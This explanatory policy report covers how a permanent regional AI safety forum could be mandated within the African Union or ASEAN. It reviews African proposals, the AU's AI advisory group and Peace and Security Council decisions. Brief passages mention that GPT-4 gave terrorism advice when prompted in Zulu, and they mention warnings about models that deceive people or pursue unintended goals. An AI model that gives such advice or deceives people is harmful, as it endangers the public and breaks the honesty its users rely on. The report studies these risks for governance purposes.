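# How a permanent regional forum on AI safety could be given a mandate within an intergovernmental body

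## What a regional AI safety forum is, and how intergovernmental bodies create one

A regional AI safety forum is a permanent body through which a region's governments work together on the harms that artificial intelligence can cause. Officials meet on a fixed schedule to tell each other about incidents, agree on what to say in international talks and try to keep their national rules compatible. Its founders usually place it inside an organisation the governments already belong to, because that organisation already has staff, a budget and a calendar of meetings.

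The idea of a regional AI safety forum is recent. The European Union has had an AI board since 2024, and Southeast Asia's leaders declared an AI safety network in October 2025. In Africa, researchers have called for a yearly meeting on AI safety and security, and the African Union's AI strategy also includes a proposal for one. Every region that wants such a body has to decide who creates it, who sits on it, whom it answers to and what it may ask of its members.

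### AI safety, AI security and the institutes that test AI

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) notes that AI safety has no universal definition. This policy brief for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, uses the term broadly to mean preventing and mitigating harm from AI systems. That harm may come from malicious use, malfunction or the wider effects of AI on society, such as job losses.

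AI security overlaps with AI safety, and writers draw the line between them in different places. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) treats security as the narrower term, covering the protection of models, data and infrastructure against malicious interference, such as the theft of a model, and the use of AI in cyber-defence. Wiaterek and colleagues add terrorism, military attack and threats to national infrastructure that AI makes easier. Governments need a definition that covers both, so AI security here means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting states and people from hostile uses of AI. Under this definition, a hospital AI system that misreads scans is a safety problem, the theft of that system is a security problem, and a faked recording of a candidate on the eve of an election is both.

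The distinction between safety and security affects who attends the forum's meetings. ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, places its digital ministers under its economic pillar and its ministers for defence and transnational crime under its political and security pillar. In the African Union, a separate Peace and Security Council holds the powers over peace and security that the heads of state delegated to it in 2004. A forum that covers both safety and security will need people from the bodies responsible for each.

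An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and others set up such institutes after the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and several have since changed "safety" in their names to "security". Some are part of government departments and others are independent. Much of their work is automated evaluation, in which staff run a model through large sets of tasks and record what it can and will do. This takes a lot of computing power, which Segun and colleagues identify as an obstacle for African research groups. Evaluators can also vary the language they test in. Wiaterek and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu.

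### Intergovernmental organisations and their layers

An intergovernmental organisation is one whose members are states. They normally found it by treaty and give it legal personality, which means that it can sign contracts, own property and conclude agreements in its own name. The treaty can also come after the founding. Five states founded ASEAN in 1967 with a political declaration, and its members gave it legal personality only forty years later in a treaty, ASEAN's *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007).

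The African Union has 55 member states and its headquarters in Addis Ababa. In 2002 it replaced the Organisation of African Unity, which was founded in 1963 and had concentrated on ending colonial rule and apartheid. The African Union has wider aims, including integrating African economies, agreeing common African positions in international negotiations, and harmonising policy between the continent's Regional Economic Communities, which are smaller groupings of neighbouring states.

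ASEAN has eleven members and a secretariat in Jakarta. Its newest member, Timor-Leste, joined on 26 October 2025 at the Kuala Lumpur summit where leaders also declared the AI safety network. The principles in ASEAN's charter include consensus and non-interference in members' internal affairs, which limit how far any ASEAN body can press a government that does not want to act.

Both organisations have roughly the same four layers.

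| Layer | African Union | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of state or government | The Assembly, with one ordinary summit a year | The Summit, twice a year |
| Ministers | The Executive Council, usually of foreign ministers; Specialised Technical Committees for particular fields | The Coordinating Council of foreign ministers; three Community Councils; ministerial bodies for particular fields |
| Ambassadors and senior officials | The Permanent Representatives Committee | The Committee of Permanent Representatives; senior officials' meetings under each group of ministers |
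| Permanent staff | The African Union Commission | The ASEAN Secretariat, under a Secretary-General |

Most business starts at the lower levels of an intergovernmental body and moves up. At the African Union, ambassadors in Addis Ababa draft the agenda and decisions for the Executive Council, which in turn prepares the Assembly's meetings. A report from an ASEAN body attached to the digital ministers' senior officials takes a longer route, going to those officials, then to the digital ministers, the Economic Community Council and finally the Summit. The level at which a forum is attached therefore determines how many committees can soften or delay its findings before a head of government sees them.

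A few reluctant governments can stop ASEAN from creating a body, but on paper they cannot stop the African Union's Assembly. Its heads of state decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, according to *The Assembly*, the African Union's guide to that organ.

### How a forum differs from its neighbours

A standing forum meets on a fixed schedule without needing a new decision for each meeting, and it has a secretariat and a body it reports to. ASEAN already runs one on political and security questions, the ASEAN Regional Forum, which has its own supporting meeting of senior officials.

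A one-off conference has none of this machinery. The meeting at Bletchley Park led to others, in South Korea and France among other places, but each depended on a government willing to host. The African Union's AI strategy asks for an "Annual Conference on AI Safety and Security in Africa", but such an event could recur for years with no staff between meetings and no organ to receive its conclusions. Segun and colleagues call for a permanent mechanism under the African Union Commission, with a first mandate of at least ten years.

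Members of an expert advisory group are chosen for their expertise and do not represent governments. The African Union has appointed one on AI, peace, security and governance. Such a group can be frank, and it can work quickly because its members don't need government approval before agreeing on wording, but it cannot commit a state to anything. Delegates to a forum are slower and more guarded because they speak for their governments, but any agreement they reach is an agreement between governments.

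A regulator has legal power over companies or public bodies, such as the power to demand documents, order a product off the market or impose a fine. A regional forum has no such power unless a law or treaty grants it, though the national regulators who sit in the forum may have it in their own countries.

A testing institute produces findings about AI systems, so it needs engineers and computers more than delegates. A forum can ask for those findings and act on them. In practice, one may develop into the other. Wiaterek and colleagues propose a permanent African task force of experts who would check whether the models in use meet safety standards, as a testing institute would. They expect it to become a forum for sharing knowledge as countries build their own testing units.

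### Mandates and founding instruments

A mandate is the text that sets a body's tasks and authority and names the organ it answers to. That organ, or the organisation it belongs to, is the parent body. Terms of reference set out details such as membership, working methods, duration and reporting dates. One document can contain both, but organisations often separate them. In Article 14 of the ASEAN charter, the heads of government committed the organisation to establishing a human rights body and left the foreign ministers to decide its terms of reference, which determined what it could do.

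The second decision can matter more than the first. The African Union's *The Permanent Representatives Committee* describes the standing sub-committees of the ambassadors' committee in Addis Ababa. The sub-committee on audit can investigate any matter, seek information from the Union's employees and hire outside experts at the Union's expense. The guide mentions only a duty to examine and consider for the sub-committee on trade. Both belong to the same committee and can draw on the same ambassadors, so the difference in strength comes from the powers in their instructions.

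A secretariat is the staff who prepare a body's meetings, keep its records and follow up its decisions. The African Union Commission does this for the whole Union, and also manages the budget and keeps the legal texts, according to Amani Africa, a think tank in Addis Ababa. Each member state deals with the body through a focal point, which is a named official or office. The ASEAN charter requires every member to maintain a national secretariat for this purpose. Without focal points, a secretariat has no specific contact in each country, and its letters wait in a ministry's general mail.

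Governments and organisations use five main instruments to found a body:

- A treaty is a binding agreement between states, normally subject to ratification in each country, and the ASEAN charter is an example.
- By a decision of heads of state, the top organ of an existing organisation uses powers that it already has; the African Union's Assembly can create any committee, working group or commission that it thinks necessary.
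- A political declaration records what leaders intend to do together, and ASEAN (2025) used this form for its AI safety network.
- Regional legislation is law that an organisation's own institutions make for its members, as the European Union did when it created its AI board through the AI Act.
- An executive, such as a commission or a secretary-general, can issue terms of reference for a group that falls within its existing responsibilities.

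An existing organ of an intergovernmental body can use its own powers to create a forum without a new treaty. A forum created this way is called a subsidiary body, and it can start small. For example, senior digital officials and telecommunications regulators from ASEAN countries set up a Working Group on AI Governance at a retreat in Phnom Penh in March 2024. Ten months later, the digital ministers expanded its task to leading and coordinating the region's AI initiatives, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance* by IMDA, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator.

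A body can sometimes be added to a treaty's text without new negotiations. The ASEAN charter has an annex that lists the organisation's ministerial bodies and the officials and subsidiary bodies under them. The Secretary-General can update this annex on the ambassadors' recommendation, without formally amending the charter. In the edition that ASEAN (2007) reprinted in January 2026, the latest change dates from 19 December 2025 and concerns a meeting of prosecutors and attorneys general. Governments do not have to ratify such updates, but the Summit must still make the political decision to authorise any new ministerial body.

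### Coordination, reporting and harmonisation

Coordination means agreeing on joint positions, sharing information and dividing up work. Two fire brigades coordinate when they agree in advance which will cover the road between their towns. Governments in an AI forum might choose one spokesperson for a United Nations negotiation, or bargain as a group with a large technology company, which is one of the tasks Segun and colleagues have in mind for an African forum.

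Reporting includes both regular reports and incident reports. An airline, for example, publishes safety figures every year, and its pilots file a report after a near miss. In an AI forum, states would report to the secretariat, and the forum would report to its parent body. Incident reports would probably be harder to obtain, because a government that files one admits that something went wrong on its territory or in its own systems.

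Policy harmonisation means making national rules compatible. One form is mutual recognition, as when two countries accept each other's driving licences even though their driving tests may differ. Guidance places fewer demands on governments. ASEAN's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026), a speech by its Secretary-General, describes the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics of 2024 as a "baseline standard" for the region. Model laws are texts that a parliament can copy, change or ignore, and they fall between guidance and binding regional law.

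Of these three tasks, a forum could do coordination well and harmonisation hardly at all. Coordination requires little from governments beyond officials' time, whereas harmonisation can require a parliament to change the law. If a mandate lists all three tasks without defining members' obligations under each, the forum will probably do mostly coordination.

### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on how to give such a forum a lasting mandate. Written proposals explain what a forum should do and why, but they were written without a working example to draw on. The records of the African Union, ASEAN and the European Union show what governments have agreed to on AI, though only over a few years. Regional bodies in other fields, some of them decades old, provide a longer record, but disease control or military dialogue may be a poor guide to AI. Statistical studies cover far more organisations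 than case histories can. They can show which features are associated with survival, but cannot easily show that those features caused it.

Surveys of national capacity indicate which governments have the people and institutions to take part in a forum, but not whether they would send anyone with authority to speak. The law on founding such bodies determines which organ can create which kinds of body, but a body that meets every legal requirement can still do nothing.

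Direct observation would be better than any of these, but there is very little of it because no regional AI safety forum has operated for long. The closest thing to one outside Europe is ASEAN's network, and only in January 2026 did The Star report that its secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (*Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026).

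## The written proposals and the arguments for and against acting regionally

The most detailed plans for a regional AI safety forum come from Africa, in three texts published between July 2024 and August 2025. Governments adopted one of them, and researchers wrote the other two. The plans differ on who would run the forum, who would attend and how long it would last. All three leave the founding instrument, the budget and the duty to report largely open.

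### The Continental AI Strategy

Ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) at an Executive Council session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. Most of it concerns development, including farming, health, education and investment, but reducing risk is one of its five focus areas, and one of its fifteen action areas covers technical standards for safe and secure AI systems. Two of its requests to the African Union Commission bear directly on a forum, namely that the Commission host the annual conference on AI safety and security and that it set up an expert group to "assess AI's impact on peace and security on the continent".

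At the conference, governments would exchange experience and discuss new risks with companies, international organisations and outside partners. The Strategy also provides for a centre of excellence to analyse risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. A separate "high-level coordination mechanism" would bring together member states, Regional Economic Communities and African Union organs under the Commission's oversight, mainly to strengthen Africa's part in global debates on AI. The conference is an open event on safety and security, whereas this mechanism has the membership of a standing forum but covers all of AI. A drafter could combine them by giving safety and security a fixed place in the mechanism's work and making the conference its yearly public meeting.

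The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. The first two years are for governance frameworks, national strategies and fundraising. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects begin in 2028. The African Union, its members and outside partners are to provide the money, but the entry for the conference has no separate budget line. Under the monitoring provisions, member states are asked to evaluate their progress on national AI strategies, and the African Union would show the results on a public dashboard. The provisions do not require states to tell their neighbours about AI incidents.

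### A task force under the Africa AI Council

Wiaterek and colleagues addressed their May 2025 proposal to a different host, the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries and various partners, started the council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025. The alliance is separate from the African Union, and at least 15 of the Union's 55 members did not belong to it. Partner organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, help develop the council's strategy and provide its secretariat.

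Under the proposal, the council would first convene a temporary working group of African AI safety experts to draft a common regional position and represent the council in international meetings. It would then arrange for the permanent task force, which would check models in use, help countries build their own testing units and eventually become a forum for those units.

Wiaterek and colleagues chose the regional level partly for speed. Recent plans for building national AI governance run for 12 to 24 months or longer, and they think a shared group of experts could start sooner. However, they expect the council to favour innovation and avoid heavy regulation. If a task force under such a host found a model unsafe, a company could ignore the finding unless a national regulator acted on it. The questions they leave for the council include the host institution, the task force's autonomy, its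 closeness to policymakers and the recruitment of staff, but not funding.

### An African Union forum beside a safety institute

Three months later, Segun and colleagues proposed an annual forum engaging all 55 African Union states. Their plan also includes a human rights approach to AI policy, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, and an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages.

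Their forum would have six functions:

- exchanging knowledge and harmonising standards
- publishing a yearly report on risks, incidents and gaps in governance
- drafting shared policy frameworks and model regulations
- negotiating collectively with technology companies
- working with Interpol, United Nations bodies and other regional security organisations on threats that cross borders
- holding public dialogues with groups outside government.

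The institute would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign models. Segun and colleagues do not explain how its findings would reach the forum, although the yearly report would be an obvious place for them.

That report also needs information from governments, but the proposal does not oblige them to supply any, so the report's writers would depend on journalists, researchers and companies. Segun and colleagues had to do the same, learning from an account published by OpenAI that someone had tried to influence Ghana's presidential election with ChatGPT. They also do not say which organ would found the forum, or who would decide whether to renew its mandate after the first ten years.

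| | Annual conference (African Union) | Task force (Wiaterek and colleagues) | Annual forum (Segun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | African Union Commission | Africa AI Council prescribes it; host institution open | African Union Commission |
| Permanence | Yearly; duration open | Permanent, after a temporary working group | Permanent, with a first mandate of at least ten years |
| Members | Member states, outside partners, international organisations, companies | Experts | All 55 member states, with regulators, researchers, security agencies and companies taking part |
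| Functions | Training, cooperation, exchange of experience | Checks on models in use, research, help for national units | Yearly report, model regulations, joint bargaining, international liaison, public dialogue |
| Funding | General fundraising for the Strategy | No source named | No source named |
| Powers | Discussion | Assessment and advice | Proposals and negotiation; no power to bind states |

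The proposals set out what their authors want, but they are not evidence that it would work. The three texts are also not independent calls for a forum, because Wiaterek and Abungu co-wrote both research proposals, and Segun and colleagues present their forum as a way to carry out the African Union's own request. The Strategy carries more political weight because ministers adopted it, but it is the least specific of the three plans.

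### The case for the regional level

One argument for acting regionally is that expertise and equipment are scarce. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, estimate that the hardware to run the largest openly available models costs between $40,000 and $300,000 or more, even refurbished. A set-up for a mid-size model costs about $4,500 to $9,000, and testing in several languages raises the cost. They suggest that African institutions pool their demand for shared computing clusters.

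Many governments could afford such a machine, even if a university group could not. Finding people who can design and interpret the tests is probably harder. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) considers it unlikely that every African country could build its own sophisticated evaluation institution, and proposes a regional safety institute operating through the African Union. Orembo works at the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. The shortage of experts supports a shared institute like this one more directly than it supports a forum of delegates. A forum would benefit from the pooled experts only if it could ask them for tests and receive the results.

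A better reason for having a forum is that governments could use it to speak jointly. When Segun and colleagues wrote, Kenya was the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that countries outside such groups miss information about risks because nobody will volunteer it to them. The African Union adds that most international meetings on AI take place in rich countries and that travel is expensive. A forum could agree on a position beforehand and send a few people to present it on behalf of many governments.

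Collective bargaining with companies would be harder because African governments also compete for those companies' investment. Segun and colleagues report that Microsoft and the technology company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024, and that Huawei plans to invest $430 million in data centres in Africa. A government negotiating over a project of that size may prefer to bargain alone. Governments might agree more easily on common security requirements than on common commercial terms, because security requirements need not affect where a company builds.

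Finally, many AI risks cross borders. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Swahili can do so in both Kenya and Tanzania, and a fraud that works on mobile payment users in one country can soon spread to another. Segun and colleagues want their early warning system to cover languages such as Swahili and Oromo, which people speak on both sides of a border. A forum would help here because the first country affected could warn the others. However, this depends on prompt reporting, and the proposals do not define the duty to report.

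### Objections and replies

A new forum could duplicate other bodies. The African Union's Strategy alone includes plans for a conference, an expert group, a centre of excellence, an advisory board and a coordination mechanism, and Smart Africa has its own council. Research bodies are appearing too. In September 2025, Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) described the continent as having no dedicated policy centre or research institute for AI safety, but by February 2026 the University of Cape Town had an AI safety research hub. At its launch, a senior British official hoped it would become a "centre of gravity for African-led research", according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*.

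The reply is that a university hub can study a risk but cannot commit governments to a response. Wiaterek and colleagues would build on existing research groups, and the Strategy asks the Commission for an inventory of centres that already work on AI. This answers the objection on research, but the Africa AI Council and an African Union forum would still overlap, since both would aim to coordinate governments. Unless the founders of either body wrote a division of labour into its mandate, ministries would receive two sets of invitations and requests on the same subject.

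Consensus could also weaken whatever a forum produced, because fifty-five governments with different interests may agree only on wording that offends none of them. Orembo describes a similar difficulty at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. Scientists there warned about models that deceive people, other participants argued for common technical standards, and a delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing those standards. In her account, the dialogue was a success but showed "limited capacity amid broad competing agendas".

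A forum can limit the damage by keeping its findings separate from its political positions. Wiaterek and colleagues want their expert group to sit within the Africa AI Council but be independent enough to work with others. The same arrangement would suit the yearly report that Segun and colleagues propose. If experts publish it under their own names, governments can dispute or ignore it but cannot negotiate its wording. Governments would still have to agree on joint positions, and some of those would be weak.

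Others may worry that regional work takes people away from national institutions. In many countries only a few officials know much about AI, and preparing for meetings in Addis Ababa leaves them less time to draft rules at home. The Strategy gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for putting it into practice. Ireri and colleagues also direct their policy advice to African governments, urging them to write safety testing into national laws, fund research institutions and support local datasets. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, calls for strengthening regional and national responses together.

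Wiaterek and colleagues reply that a regional task force would give countries time to develop their own strategies and would then help them set up testing units. This is plausible if the task force trains national staff, but less so if it hires them away. Such staff may be scarce, since Segun and colleagues found evidence of safety work in only about a quarter of the African states they examined. An annual meeting needs far fewer people than a testing body. The objection is therefore a reason to start with a small forum and to plan early for regional staff to return to national posts.

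The last objection is that a forum would produce little beyond declarations. Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, examined 99 African Union policy documents and public statements on AI from 2017 to 2024 and concluded that the organisation is asserting an African approach to AI "before the material conditions exist to sustain it". More narrowly, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises the Strategy for endorsing transparent AI systems but giving little detail on how to achieve them.

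In September 2024, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety, asked in the title of a critique whether the Strategy contained "Concrete Safety Proposals or High-tech Hype". Segun and colleagues cite the critique to support their point that the Strategy puts little emphasis on technical safety measures. Their example is disinformation, which the Strategy recognises as a risk without offering robust systems to detect it.

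Turobov's own analysis partly answers the objection. He sees the African Union's documents as a way to mobilise institutions while resources are still short, and a declaration can do that if someone later acts on it. Researchers have already used the request for a conference to argue for a permanent forum. But the objection remains strong against a plan with no budget or reporting dates, because outsiders have no deadline by which to judge whether it has failed. Founders could answer the objection by publishing a budget, a date for the first report and the name of the office responsible for it.

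### What "safety" should cover

António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, opened the Geneva dialogue by arguing that safety travels with the technology when countries align their testing, risk measurement and rules on responsibility. Orembo objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety means. She distinguishes model risks, which come from what an AI system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses it and where. Model risks include deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and a welfare system that offers no appeal.

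Orembo accepts that model risks are serious but objects that international testing concentrates on them and misses harms already occurring in Africa. A model can pass every laboratory test and still cause harm in a country where courts are weak, few records exist and nobody tested the model in the local language. She cites a United Nations scientific panel's finding that AI had translated antibiotics as insecticides. Safeguards such as transparency reports also depend on local institutions, since disclosure changes little unless a regulator, court or newspaper can act on it.

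Wiaterek and colleagues put more weight on extreme risks. They think African leaders have given bias more attention than other dangers, and that advanced AI could cause large-scale devastation or even human extinction. Segun and colleagues define safety more broadly than either, including job losses, carbon emissions and electronic waste. The Strategy's description of safe and secure systems starts with unauthorised access and data breaches, which this report defines as AI security, but its list of threats also includes disinformation and military use.

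Ireri and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They focus on severe harm from the most advanced models, but ask how African conditions could bring it about. Under their definition, a severe harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5% of its annual output. AI must also have been necessary to magnify an existing danger, and the harm must come too fast for ordinary institutions to cope.

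The economic part of this definition matters for smaller countries. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, economic damage is severe when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold Ireri and colleagues propose would be $1 billion for a country with an annual output of $20 billion. A company using the higher figure could overlook a loss that such a country might never recover from.

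However, the speed condition excludes much of what concerns Orembo. For example, it would not cover a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of loans over ten years, because the harm is not sudden. Ireri and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework concentrates on AI's effect on existing dangers and does not properly account for entirely new kinds of risk.

The choice of definition would change a forum's agenda. A forum that concentrated on model risks would need access to advanced models, which Orembo notes even the existing safety institutes get through voluntary arrangements with companies. Its delegates would come largely from security agencies and technical bodies, and much of their evidence would come from abroad. Some of that evidence would still be useful. Ireri and colleagues think that AI systems pursuing unintended goals would fail in much the same ways everywhere,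 although unfamiliar conditions in Africa might expose those failures.

A forum on deployment risks would need health ministries, financial regulators and data protection authorities. It could begin sooner, because hospitals, banks and public offices in its member states hold much of the evidence. Orembo would also include civil society groups, which often learn of harms before officials do.

Governments would find parts of this second agenda uncomfortable, because they would have to discuss each other's conduct in the forum, and sometimes their own. Segun and colleagues include surveillance by African states among the risks they describe, and report activists' concern about police use of facial recognition in Uganda. Governments may find it easier to talk about dangerous foreign models, even where systems their own ministries bought are doing more harm.

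A mandate can cover both kinds of risk if it treats them differently. Sudden and severe harm calls for governments to notify each other within days. The thresholds of Ireri and colleagues offer a starting point for this, but a warning system would need to act well before thousands of people had died. Slower harms suit a yearly report, in which experts can compare countries and civil society groups can submit evidence. If the founders write only "safety" into the mandate, each government will decide for itself what it has to report.

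## What the African Union has set up so far

The African Union has a group of AI experts with a secretariat, a four-year term and a duty to report to the Union's Peace and Security Council. Its member states do not yet have a forum of their own on AI safety. The Council asked for an African forum on AI in March 2025 but did not repeat the request at its next ministerial meeting on the subject, in April 2026. Between those meetings, the heads of state created a yearly AI conference, but they gave it no explicit role in safety.

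### The Council's request for an advisory group

The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which has fifteen member states, held its first meeting on AI on 13 June 2024, five weeks before ministers adopted the Continental AI Strategy. In its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214* (2024), the Council made many requests to the African Union Commission, including a study of AI's effects on peace, democracy and development, harmonised regulatory frameworks for responsible AI, and a Common African Position, an agreed text that African governments can take into international negotiations.

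In one request, the Council asked the Commission's peace and security department to create an advisory group on AI, peace, security and good governance, in coordination with the infrastructure and energy department. The request also calls for options for governing AI across the continent, including its military uses, and a report to the Council every six months.

The Council's wording makes the Commission responsible for reporting, but Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025) treats reporting as part of the group's own mandate. This affects who has to explain a missing report. Under the Council's wording it is a commissioner, whereas under the paper's reading it would be outside experts who do not run a department.

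Amani Africa also considers the group to be the expert group proposed in the Strategy. If so, the Commission has met one of the two requests in the Strategy that are directly relevant to a forum. The other was for an annual conference on AI safety and security.

### How the Advisory Group works

The peace and security department issued the group's terms of reference in February 2025, and the group first met on 6 March. A summary in the Union's document repository, the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, sets out the main terms:

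- Members come from Africa's regions, African Union departments, the United Nations and think tanks.
- The term is four years, and the Commission can renew it.
- The Council's secretariat also serves the group.
- Reports are due every six months.

The group's tasks include supporting the use of AI in peacebuilding, early warning of conflict, cybersecurity, and elections and other democratic processes. It also advises on ethical military uses of AI and on reducing misinformation.

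Accounts of the group's size differ. TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* and The Eastleigh Voice's *AU calls for stronger AI regulations to tackle terrorism and political instability* both give nine members. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* gives five, one from each African Union region. According to Amani Africa, experts from the five regions attended the first meeting alongside the two Commission departments, a United Nations technology office and a network of think tanks. The count of nine may include one seat for each of those four bodies in addition to the five regional experts.

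It is also unclear when the group's term ends. The Institute for Security Studies gives the term as 2024 to 2028, but a four-year term starting at the first meeting would end in March 2029. The date matters because renewal is the obvious time to change the group's tasks or membership.

The regional experts, like the members of other expert groups, do not speak for governments. The group's chair, Samson Itodo, runs the Nigerian civil society organisation Yiaga Africa and had briefed the Council at its June 2024 meeting.

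The group also depends more on the Commission than a committee of the Council would. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Terms of Reference for the Peace and Security Council Sub-Committee on Counter-Terrorism* (2025) describe that sub-committee as a subsidiary body of the Council, founded under the Council's protocol. The Council instead asked the Commission to create the AI group. The Commission therefore decides whether the group continues after its first term, although the Council could ask it to renew the mandate.

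Officials already turn to the group for new work on AI. Two weeks after its first meeting, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the Commission, proposed that it give technical support on a range of tasks, above all developing strong regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Peace, Security and Governance in Africa* (2025), he also sought support for counterterrorism and for monitoring AI's effects on society. The group met in Nairobi in December 2025 to discuss its plans and the Common African Position, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In March 2026, the Council directed the Commission, and the group in particular, to ensure that the position covers issues relating to women.

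### The forum requested in 2025

The Council held its first ministerial meeting on AI on 20 March 2025. It wanted the Commission to organise an African forum where partners and other stakeholders would share ways of using AI for peace, security and governance. Amani Africa's *March monthly Digest 2025* (2025) also records calls for an annual conclave on Africa's position in global AI governance and for a monitoring mechanism, such as an African Union Watch Centre. The centre would follow AI developments and regularly inform member states, the Regional Economic Communities and the Union.

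Together, these three proposals come close to a standing forum. The conclave would provide a yearly meeting for agreeing joint positions, and the Watch Centre would supply information between meetings. But the Council did not combine them into one body, and in proposing the forum it described AI mainly as a tool for peace and security. A forum with that focus could spend its time on software for predicting conflicts and very little on failures in that software.

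The Council also asked for an African charter on AI, a fund, a centre of excellence, a training academy and a network of national AI centres. Amani Africa criticised the Council for adding so much while earlier requests were still pending. In its March communiqué, the Council did not follow up on the study or the six-monthly reports it had requested nine months before, and it did not acknowledge the Continental AI Strategy. Amani Africa expected such omissions to make implementation harder, because the Commission could not tell whether the Council had changed its policy or forgotten its earlier decisions.

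### The communiqué of April 2026

Ministers returned to the subject on 16 April 2026. Morocco's foreign minister proposed African mechanisms for monitoring, early warning and rapid response to manipulated information, according to Aldar's *FM Calls for AI that Serves Peace, Security, Sustainable Development in Africa*. Algeria Press Service's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026) reported that an Algerian minister called for an integrated continental framework.

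The outcome was more cautious. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339* (2026), five paragraphs bear most directly on a forum.

| Paragraph | Council's wording | Subject | What the Commission has to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | "Requests" the Commission to "expedite" | The study and the Common African Position | Two finished documents, with no deadline |
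| 9 | "Advocates" | AI governance frameworks or a charter, developed progressively | Nothing specific |
| 16 | "Directs" the Commission to "explore" | A Centre of Excellence for research, policy coordination and training | An examination of the idea |
| 17 | "Encourages" | A network of national AI centres that would help Africa speak with one voice | Nothing specific |
| 19 | "Requests" | Monitoring of AI, with the Advisory Group, and advice on regulation | Periodic reports, with no fixed interval |

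The communiqué does not mention the African forum, the annual conclave or the Watch Centre. The day before the meeting, Amani Africa had identified the forum and the Watch Centre as decisions ministers could follow up. Paragraph 19 gives some of the Watch Centre's monitoring work to the Commission and the Advisory Group, which avoids the cost of a new institution. The paragraph on national centres keeps the conclave's aim of a common African voice, but without a yearly meeting.

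The Council did not cancel its earlier requests. The communiqué opens by recalling the decisions of June 2024 and March 2025, so supporters of a forum can still cite them. Their case would be stronger if the Council had repeated the request and given the Commission a deadline.

The Council's reporting requirement also became less precise. In June 2024 the Council wanted a report every six months, but in April 2026 it asked for "periodic reports". Itodo briefed the ministers in person the same day, so the Council was receiving some information from the group. But a briefing is easier to postpone than a written report with a due date, and outsiders cannot check its contents unless someone publishes them.

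The Council also asked the Commission to add AI tools gradually to the Continental Early Warning System, which looks for signs of coming conflict. Officials from the Union and the regional communities had already adopted a roadmap for this after a workshop in Kigali in November 2025. The early warning system proposed by Segun and colleagues has a different purpose, which is to detect harm caused by AI. The same staff might eventually do both. They can watch for hate speech and troop movements to detect conflict, but to detect AI failures they would need reports from the hospitals, banks and ministries that use the systems.

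### What the Council's verbs commit the Commission to

"Requests" and "directs" assign the Commission a task. "Encourages" expresses support without assigning one, and paragraph 17 does not name who should organise the network. "Explore" only requires looking into something, so the Commission could comply with paragraph 16 by submitting a short paper that advises against a Centre of Excellence.

This makes the direction to explore a centre weaker than the earlier request to establish an advisory group, although "directs" sounds firmer than "requests". The Council also added "following due process" to paragraph 16, which leaves room for the Union's other organs to examine the proposal. The timing would be awkward because the Union is still reviewing its existing entities. By February 2026 an ambassadors' sub-committee on structural reforms had considered 37 of them, and a second phase of the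 review was still to come.

The African Union may eventually define the force of its decisions more clearly. In *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026), its Assembly of heads of state told ambassadors to complete a study on how to categorise the decisions of the Union's policy organs, with recommendations due in June 2026.

The outcome of the Council's earlier requests is a better guide than its choice of verb. The Council requested both the Advisory Group and the study in June 2024. The group met within nine months, but the study was still unfinished after 22 months. Appointing a few experts is much easier than completing research on an entire continent, and a Common African Position also requires governments with different interests to agree.

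Climate policy provides a less encouraging precedent. The Council asked for a study on climate change and conflict in May 2018, and Amani Africa's digest shows that in March 2025 it was still asking the Commission to finish it. The AI study is much newer and may move faster, but seven years of reminders suggest that asking the Commission to expedite a study achieves little on its own.

### The Assembly's decisions of February 2026

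The Union's heads of state acted more firmly than the Council when they met in Addis Ababa on 14 and 15 February 2026. They decided to establish an annual "AI for Africa Conference", where leaders, development banks, universities, companies and civil society are to discuss Africa's digital future. The first had taken place in Cape Town on 30 September and 1 October 2025, during South Africa's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the African Union.

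The new conference is different from the annual safety conference proposed in the Strategy. The decision does not list safety among the new conference's purposes, provide a secretariat, or name an organ to receive the conclusions. There is no public record of the Commission ever holding the safety conference.

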